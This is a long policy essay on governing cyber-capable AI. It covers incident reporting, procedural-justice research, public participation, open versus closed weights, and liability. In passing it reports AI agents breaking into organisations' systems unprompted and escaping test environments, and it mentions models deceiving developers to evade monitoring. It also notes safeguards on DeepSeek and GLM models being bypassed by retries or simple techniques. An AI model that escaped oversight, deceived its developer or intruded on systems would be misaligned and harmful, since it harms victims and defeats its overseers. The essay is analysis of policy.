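California's definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify under the second criterion, while the Australian one probably would not. The EU's rules are broader, but because of their gap for models used only inside a company, they may not cover an intrusion by an internal research model.

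Neither law's reporting deadline would have started running in the 58 days before OpenAI noticed the Australian intrusion. A developer that looks less carefully therefore has fewer incidents to report. Hiding an incident can also save money. Suppose reporting one would cost a developer $20 million in lost contracts, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering one it conceals. Concealment is then cheaper on average unless discovery would cost the company more than $200 million. California's penalty alone is far below that, but the EU's could reach it for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion.

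These reports go to regulators in Brussels and Sacramento. The more basic gap is that neither scheme requires the developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. Data-breach laws often require notice to victims, but usually only when personal data is involved. A better rule would require the developer to contact the victim's security team directly within three days of finding credible evidence of a break-in, and to share whatever it knew by then. If the model had broken into the systems of a hospital that the twelve-person firm tests, the hospital could change its passwords and call in the firm while the developer was still working out what had happened.

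## What makes people trust a safeguard

Trust is what people believe about an institution, and trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves that trust, so either can exist without the other. If a developer promptly tells a hospital that its model broke into the hospital's systems, the hospital gets some evidence that the developer is honest. A reassuring monthly newsletter might win just as much trust while giving the hospital very little information.

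The British philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, argues for "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy." Bernard Madoff's investors trusted him too much, and he stole their savings. According to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of this work for a British assessment of university research, to trust wisely people need some sense of whether others are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. A hospital could sensibly trust a developer to find flaws in software, but not to judge a small competitor fairly.

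British courts trusted the Horizon software for years even though it was unreliable. The twelve-person firm, by contrast, could be entirely honest and still have little proof that a reviewer would accept.

### Why people accept decisions they dislike

In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, the psychologist Tom Tyler drew on interviews with 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Whether they thought the procedure was fair strongly affected how satisfied they were and what they thought of the authorities.

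Tyler's theory of procedural justice has four elements. Two concern the decision: whether people can give their side first (voice) and whether the decision-maker is unbiased (neutrality). In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler classifies the other two as concerning personal treatment: whether the decision-maker shows respect and seems to have good motives. Tyler writes in the journal of the American Judges Association that people accept losing more willingly when the procedure is fair.

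In the 1980s, New Jersey began sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to a quick, informal arbitration hearing, hoping to clear a backlog. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that cases took longer to finish, because private settlements fell from 92% to 45% as people chose a hearing instead. Both plaintiffs and defendants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or saving money.

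MacCoun also describes a study of arbitration in federal courts across nine states, where either side could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial. People's decisions to accept the award were more closely associated with how fair they thought the hearing was (0.47 on a standardised scale) than with the size of the award (0.20).

### Does fair treatment cause trust?

These are correlations, and existing trust could explain them by shaping how people report their treatment. Someone who trusts the police may describe a traffic stop as fair, while someone who distrusts them may describe an identical stop as harassment.

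*Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith, 2020) tested whether fair treatment makes people see the police as legitimate, meaning that they accept police authority as rightful. The study used seven rounds of interviews with 1,354 young offenders. If fair treatment has this effect, a person who rates the police as fairer than usual in one round should see them as more legitimate than usual in the next. This rarely happened. Stable differences between people, along with their earlier views of legitimacy, explained most of the association between perceived fairness and legitimacy. However, young offenders may be unusually hard to win over, and the study would miss an effect that faded between interviews.

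Experiments can separate cause from effect more clearly. Between December 2009 and June 2010, police in Queensland, Australia, randomly divided 60 roadside breath-testing operations. At 30, officers gave the usual test, which took under 20 seconds. At the other 30, they followed a script that covered Tyler's four elements. They told drivers that the stop was random, explained why drink-driving worried them, asked for suggestions and thanked the driver. The officers had a cue card and a ten-minute briefing.

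The researchers gave drivers 21,000 questionnaires and got back 2,762 (13.2%), according to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*. Of the drivers who heard the script, 17.4% said the stop had changed their views of the police, compared with 12.5% of the others, but the question didn't ask whether their views had improved or worsened. The satisfaction results are easier to interpret. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports that drivers who heard the script were more satisfied by 0.18 standard deviations. If you picked one driver at random from each group, the one who had heard the script would be more satisfied about 55% of the time.

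Police in Scotland tried to repeat the experiment in the winter of 2013–14, using a checklist of messages and a leaflet. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports that drivers' satisfaction and their trust in the officers fell relative to the control group. The intervention had no significant effect on trust in the police generally or on police legitimacy. Many Scottish officers already explained their stops and chatted with drivers, so perhaps the checklist made a natural conversation more awkward. A developer that adds polite stock phrases to its refusal letters could have the same problem.

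### Training police to be fairer

Chicago randomly assigned its police officers dates for a training course in procedural justice, so that researchers could compare trained officers with those still waiting. An analysis published in 2020 reported large falls in complaints and in the use of force, but it mistakenly didn't adjust for the different sizes of the groups that trained each month.

Wood, Tyler and colleagues (2021), in *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force"*, corrected their own work and withdrew the stronger conclusions. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, then applied a more precise method to six years of data on 5,537 officers. Their main estimate was that training reduced complaints by 5%, but the data were consistent with anything from a 13% fall to a 4% rise. They estimated that it reduced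 use of force by 18% (range 3% to 32%), or about 50 fewer uses a month from roughly 280 before training. The use-of-force estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they excluded the final year of training, in which some officers may have volunteered ahead of their assigned dates.

The most detailed American trial took place in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, chose 120 high-crime residential streets and 28 officers. They paired similar officers and randomly chose one from each pair for 40 hours of training in procedural justice. The other officer received half a day of training on tactics for policing high-crime streets and on collecting data for the study. Each group then patrolled half of the streets for nine months.

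Observers rode along on 129 shifts without knowing which officers had taken the longer course. The officers who had taken it listened more and showed people less disrespect. They also made over 60% fewer arrests, but the study had only 28 officers, so a few unusual ones could change that figure a lot. During the trial, recorded crime was 14% lower on their streets than on the comparison streets. In the following six months, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Calls to the police about crime did not differ significantly in either period.

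Residents of those streets became less likely than the comparison group to say that police harassed people or used too much force. But their views of police fairness and legitimacy barely changed. One reason may be that officers outside the study still did 39% to 51% of the policing there, depending on the city.

Training also changed officers' behaviour in a larger trial in Mexico City. Canales, Santini and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, compared 966 trained officers and managers with a control group. They used mystery shoppers, people posing as members of the public, to see how officers acted. The training worked better when an officer's managers had taken it too, and less well for officers who patrolled more dangerous areas.

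Together, the trials provide good evidence that training can change how officers treat people, but much weaker evidence that it increases legitimacy. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a review of 40 evaluations in which people were more satisfied and cooperative after procedural-justice interventions, but the effect on legitimacy was not statistically significant. Only seven evaluations measured legitimacy, and their combined estimate was positive, so the review doesn't rule out a real effect.

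Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, sensibly value fair treatment for its own sake and make only modest predictions about whether it will lead people to obey the law. An AI developer should similarly give the firm reasons and a chance to reply because doing so is fair and helps correct mistakes. The developer shouldn't count on this to win the firm's trust, especially since nearly all of these experiments involved officers talking to people face to face, and the firm will probably deal with a web form.

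### The citizens who questioned Harvard's scientists

Trust in a whole policy may depend more on who helped write it than on how politely people are treated. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments with recombinant DNA, and its neighbours in Cambridge worried that bacteria might escape. One day in June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced safety guidelines based largely on scientists' own proposals. That evening Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing on the research. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

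The city paused the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field. They included a nurse, a nun and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. If they couldn't agree on rules that the city council would accept, the research faced a complete ban.

The board met in public twice a week that autumn. Harvard and MIT scientists had to explain their experiments to people who didn't know the vocabulary and could keep asking questions until the answers made sense. The board also held debates between supporters of competing safety rules. Scientists disagreed about the risks, so members could compare their arguments without taking any one expert's word.

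The residents allowed the research but asked for more than the federal government did, including a city biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The federal guidelines covered only scientists with NIH funding, but the city's ordinance of February 1977 applied to everyone doing such research in Cambridge. This broader coverage later mattered a great deal because many of the laboratories that opened there belonged to private companies.

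The growth of biotechnology in Cambridge shows that the ordinance didn't drive the industry away, but it is weak evidence that the ordinance attracted it. Harvard and MIT were already there and may have attracted companies anyway. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, started near San Francisco in 1976, before any American city had such a law. Several other places, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and Bloomington, Indiana, also wrote local rules, but Bloomington did not develop a biotechnology industry like Cambridge's. A fair test would compare all of these places with similar ones that held no hearings.

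We can't learn much about the board's rules from the later safety record either, because the disasters people feared happened neither in Cambridge nor in places with looser rules. The NIH began relaxing its own guidelines within a few years. But one success is enough to disprove the claim that ordinary people can't understand a technical subject well enough to write workable rules for it.

### Whom people trust to govern AI

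Public trust in AI regulators varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of adults in 25 countries, 89% of those in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

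Americans don't seem to trust companies much more than the government on AI. In another Pew survey, from August 2024, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. A 2023 study of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG found that people had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations, and the least in governments and businesses.

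All three surveys predate the break-ins and the government orders of 2026, so opinion may have changed considerably. They also don't measure whether people's trust is deserved. Trust is four times as high in India as in Greece, but India's regulators aren't necessarily that much better. Very few respondents can have seen how any regulator tests a model, and Americans can't check their government's testing framework because it is unpublished.

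### Public participation in AI rules

Companies and governments have tried asking the public what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's list, and it showed less social bias in the company's tests than a model trained on Anthropic's list. In March 2024, the company said it had added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

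In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave, compared their answers with its Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), and changed some of the text. The company chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

In 2024, scammers were using AI-generated videos of celebrities in online advertisements. Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and brought together about 450 volunteers for online discussions in small groups. The volunteers supported making platforms responsible for scam advertisements, and the legislature passed a law with similar rules that July. The government might have passed a similar law anyway, since few people defend scam advertisements.

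Cambridge's residents had more power than the participants in the company exercises because the city could ban the research, which gave Harvard's scientists a strong reason to answer residents' questions. A developer could give a similar board, with members from hospitals and small security firms, the power to delay changes to its vetting rules. Without that power, the members might spend months giving advice that the developer had no intention of following. The board would also need access to confidential evidence and some protection from competitors, who might try to use the board to slow the developer down.

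### When a good procedure hides a bad safeguard

Having a say can make a procedure seem fairer to people even when it can't affect the decision. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set work targets for students. Some students could give their opinion before the decision, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, and those who never spoke rated it least fair. Those who spoke afterwards rated it in between, although it was too late for them to influence the target.

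This result fits one of two explanations for why people value a hearing. Early researchers thought people wanted to influence the outcome, in which case a sham hearing should eventually disappoint them. Later work by Lind and Tyler suggested that people also value a hearing as a sign of respect. MacCoun warns that this leaves people open to manipulation, because an institution can show respect without giving up any control.

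A visible procedure can therefore lead people to trust a safeguard that doesn't deserve it, at least for a while. A developer could answer every appeal within a day and thank the user for explaining, but almost never correct a mistake. Testing the appeals system with cases whose right answers are already known might expose the problem, but asking users whether they felt heard would not.

Suppose an outside evaluator submits 40 appeals, half against bans the evaluator knows were mistakes and half against justified bans. The results below are invented.

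| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real users who say they felt heard | 80% | 80% |
| Mistaken bans reversed | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Justified bans reversed | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Developer B's users are just as satisfied, but its reviewers reverse mistaken and justified bans at the same rate, so they are no better than chance at telling the two apart. An observer could not tell this from the overall reversal rates, 45% and 15%.

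Public consultations need a different test, because there is usually no right answer to check them against. An outsider can compare the rules before and after, and look for changes that went against the institution's interests. If a developer accepts 30 suggestions about wording but rejects every one that would delay a release or let an outsider overrule it, the consultation probably had little influence on the decisions that matter most. The developer might have good reasons for each rejection, so it should publish the suggestions along with its replies. The twelve-person firm could then see whether anyone had asked for outside review of permanent bans, and how the developer had replied.

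## Where the comparison with courts breaks down

An outside board that reviews permanent bans would protect the twelve-person firm from an unfair developer. It would do much less to protect hospitals from a criminal group that deserved its ban, because the group could download a slightly older model that no developer can switch off.

Courts rarely have this problem. In the case against the bookkeeper, the police know who she is, and they can stop the thefts by arresting her or having her account frozen. The court has months to weigh the evidence. The judge's authority comes from the law, so the bookkeeper must obey the ruling whether or not she agreed to it. If the ruling is wrong, a later court can release her and the state can pay her compensation, although neither gives her back the lost years.

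Court-like safeguards need an identifiable person, a point where someone can stop the use, time to deliberate, a decision-maker with lawful authority, and harm that somebody can reverse or pay for. A closed model, which runs only on servers its developer controls or approves, meets some of these conditions. The developer can usually check who a customer is and can suspend an account in seconds. It can spend two weeks reviewing an application, but its filter has to accept or block each request almost instantly. Its authority over the customer comes only from a contract. Some harm is reversible, since a hospital can restore its records from a backup after an outage, but the death of a patient during that outage is not.

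### After the weights are public

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, their requests never reach the developer, so it can't filter them, log them or ban the user. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights gives up these controls permanently. A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people with the weights can often undo that training. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, because when it occasionally refused a task, they got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

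The last decision a developer can enforce is therefore whether to publish the weights, and two Chinese companies handled it differently in 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable security models. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

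Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), and it still beat its predecessor. Leaving out training data is probably sturdier than teaching refusals, because anyone who wants the missing skill has to supply the data and computing power to train it back in. But on these figures, it lowered the score by only about a tenth.

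### A head start of a few months

Vetting users of a closed model mainly delays other people's access to its capabilities until an open model catches up. To estimate the delay, researchers find the earliest closed model that performed as well as a given open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of general ability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a similar comparison for cybersecurity in *The Epoch Brief*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published its own results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

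| Open model | Ability | How far behind | Counted up to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | General | 93 days | December 3 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General | 177 days | December 3 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months | October | Mantell and Stewart |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months | The model's release in June | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months | The model's release in June | CAISI |

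The measured gap depends on the end date, because it grows until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Some of the cyber scores also rest on only a few tests. Developers may have had equally capable private models earlier, in which case open models are further behind the best existing models. Still, all of these estimates of the head start are between two and seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

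Defenders can do a lot before a new capability becomes widely available. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were widely available. They also found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek's model.

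### Models that nobody has a list of

House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators, working with the House's China committee, found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. According to their report, as covered in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures don't show how widely Americans use these models.

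An emergency order would work very differently against an open-weight model. In June, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 within hours of receiving one letter. An order against a Qwen model would have to reach every company running a copy, and nobody has a list of those companies. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees warned that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions.

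The White House's voluntary vetting may not cover open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, August 5, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the framework would exempt open models and focus on the top American products. This made some sense, since Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer and open models were less capable. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 nine days later, and Amazon, which the US government could more easily ask to take part, released Ergo's weights on December 1. An exemption would leave open models unreviewed before release, the only time a review could still prevent it. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't confirm whether the exemption survived.

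### The case for open release

The best argument for open weights is that they limit the power of gatekeepers, including the developers and officials whose mistakes and abuses court-like safeguards are meant to restrain. If the twelve-person firm had been using a downloaded model to test a hospital in June, the Commerce Department's letter would not have interrupted its work, and a developer that sells a rival scanner could not have banned the firm. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model after closed models' safeguards blocked its emergency investigation.

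Open models also solve some problems that procedures only reduce. A firm that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send a developer details of its clients' unrepaired flaws, so it needn't worry about who reads the developer's logs. Researchers can study the weights without asking permission, signing a confidentiality agreement or accepting redactions. A user can keep a version that works, whereas the provider of a closed model can change or retire it.

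Competition lowers the price of defence too. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. A small hospital might check its older software only at the lower price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses that large companies might never have pursued. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf on a phone with no signal.

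The argument from scrutiny is limited because weights don't reveal how a developer made the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A researcher could therefore examine a model for a hidden loyalty but might not be able to trace where the loyalty came from.

The case for release seems convincing for most models. It is weakest for models that would give attackers serious help they can't already download, because the developer can end a delay at any time but can never take back a release. A longer review makes sense for those models.

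### More decisions than judges could read

Closed models have their own problems, starting with scale. Suppose a developer handles 100 million requests a day and its filter flags 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for its newer filters. At five minutes each, reading all 50,000 flagged requests would take about 520 people working eight-hour days, and most users would give up before their request was reviewed.

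Governments deal with large caseloads by giving routine cases less attention. A camera can issue a speeding fine, and only drivers who object go to court. A developer could let software refuse requests but require a person to approve any ban. It could also have reviewers read a random 1,000 of the day's flags, which would take about 83 hours and estimate the share of false alarms to within about three percentage points. The developer could learn from this sample that its filter often misjudges penetration testers, but that wouldn't help a firm whose urgent request the filter had just refused.

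### Judges with only a contract behind them

A developer also lacks a court's legal powers. It can't order a hospital to hand over records or a witness to tell the truth, and its harshest penalty is to stop doing business with someone. A banned attacker can go to another company. Sharing bans between developers would prevent this, but it would make mistaken bans much more harmful.

American securities law shows how a legislature can make a private body's rulings subject to public review. FINRA, a private organisation, can fine stockbrokers or expel them from the industry. A broker can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, and then to a federal court. Congress could create a similar right of appeal against permanent AI bans that developers share, so that the twelve-person firm's appeal wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Such a law still wouldn't reach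 people who run open models, because they don't need anyone's approval to use them.

### Agents that nobody can deter

Courts discourage crime partly by threatening people with punishment, but that threat does not work on an AI agent. In the break-ins of 2026, no customer had told the agents to attack anyone. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and a person who gave an agent an innocent task may not have had one. Besides the companies' own reports of such problems, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions independent security researchers who also found agents escaping from test environments.

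The law can still hold someone liable for the harm an AI agent causes. In England, if a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its keeper is generally liable, however strong the cage was. Legislators could apply the same rule to whoever runs an AI agent, which would give companies a reason to contain their agents without a court having to decide what an agent intended. With a closed model, the developer can usually trace the agent to an account through its logs. But if an agent runs an open model on a hacked server, investigators may never find out who runs it.

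### Harms that can't happen even once

Courts can tolerate some mistakes because each one does limited damage and judges can learn from it. A steady error rate is much more alarming if a single error could kill millions of people. If each release of a powerful model had an independent 1% chance of enabling such a catastrophe, the chance of at least one after 50 releases would be about 40%. Compensation would be meaningless on that scale, since no developer could pay it and many of the victims would be dead.

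Courts mostly judge past events, but a safeguard against harm from dual-use AI has to work before the harm happens, with very little evidence about how well it works. Licensing a nuclear power station is a closer comparison, because the operator must show that the plant is safe before switching it on. But engineers can predict how a reactor will behave far more reliably than anyone can predict what strangers will do with a general-purpose model.

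### Protecting the targets

One response to these gaps is to worry less about who has a model and more about what it could damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences, of which making models behave well is only one part, and call resilience "the most neglected component today." They also think institutions need serious reform to keep doing their jobs. The paper builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate, superintelligent species.

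Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, make a legal case for regulating particular uses of AI and the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and check code, and each use raises different concerns. A rule for all of them ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" because it can rely on little except technical features such as the model's size.

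For a hospital, that chain includes slow repairs, old equipment and untested backups. Suppose 100 groups attack hospitals in a year, and half use open models or no AI at all. Even perfect vetting of closed models would leave 50 attacks. Backups that let a hospital recover in one day instead of 20 would reduce the damage from all 100 attacks, and would also help after a fire.

The main reply is that some attacks move faster than any defence. When Mozilla publishes a security fix for Firefox, attackers can study it before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of the browser. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal passwords, and the attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Browser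 makers can shorten this delay, but a hospital may run a scanner that its manufacturer updates once a year. In biology, people would need months to make and distribute a vaccine against a new virus.

Kapoor and colleagues' own account of change makes this reply stronger. They argue that organisations adapt much more slowly than AI improves. If so, hospitals will also be slow to strengthen their defences, while a criminal group can download a model without first reforming an institution. The two positions still overlap, since Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Controls on closed models can give hospitals and software makers a few months, which they have to use to prepare. The balance between resilience and restriction should depend on the danger. Software makers can repair most flaws, so resilience deserves most of the effort in cybersecurity, while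 the case for restricting a model is much stronger if it could help someone make a pandemic virus.

### Counting plutonium, and counting chips

Nuclear inspectors control a dangerous technology by tracking a material instead of judging people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting material from civilian plants to weapons. It does this much as a shop takes stock. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 102 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

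Nuclear inspection works because plutonium is hard to make and anyone who takes some leaves less behind. But in a large plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% could hide the loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors can also miss secret plants, as they did in Iraq before 1991. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) overstates the IAEA's inspection powers by treating them as a kind of veto. In 1992 inspectors found and reported signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

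Software has no close equivalent because a thief can copy a model and leave the original untouched, so an inspector who counted the developer's files afterwards would find nothing missing. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each would take up 320 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

Computing power is the nearest thing AI has to plutonium. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and a data centre with tens of thousands of them uses too much electricity to hide easily. From a register of chips, governments could learn who is able to train a frontier model, but not what the chips were being used for, since the same ones can forecast the weather. The register would also need frequent revision. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,250 in three years.

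Running an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one. AISI estimated that one attempt by GLM-5.2 to attack a simulated company network cost about $46. A register of chips wouldn't detect computing use that small. Counting chips might therefore delay the next dangerous model, but it couldn't control the use of one that people had already downloaded.

### Which safeguards still work

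The table applies the conditions to each of the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Do closed models meet the condition? | Do open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters with a set threshold | Control over the model's answers | Yes, though filters make mistakes | Only if the person running the model keeps the filter on |
| Independent testing | Access to the model, and someone who can act on the results | Partly, because the developer controls access | Anyone can test the weights, but results can stop a release only if testing comes first |
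| Vetted access | An identifiable user and a way to refuse them | Yes, unless someone lies or steals an account | No, once the weights are public |
| Notice, reasons and a reply | A known user and time to hear from them | Yes for applications and most bans, but not for every request | Rarely relevant, because the developer can't cut anyone off |
| Emergency orders | Someone who can stop the use at once | Yes | No, although an order could delay a release |
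| Logs and outside audits | Complete records that users can't alter | Partly, because developers choose what to log and show | Only inside organisations that keep such records |
| Correction and compensation | A traceable cause, and harm that someone can reverse or pay for | Often, but not for a catastrophe | Sometimes, if investigators can find who ran the model |
| Public participation in the rules | A decision-maker who can carry out the result | Yes, if the developer or a law makes it binding | Mostly before release |
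| Resilience, such as tested backups | Targets with the time and money to prepare | Yes, whichever model an attacker uses | Yes, for the same reason |
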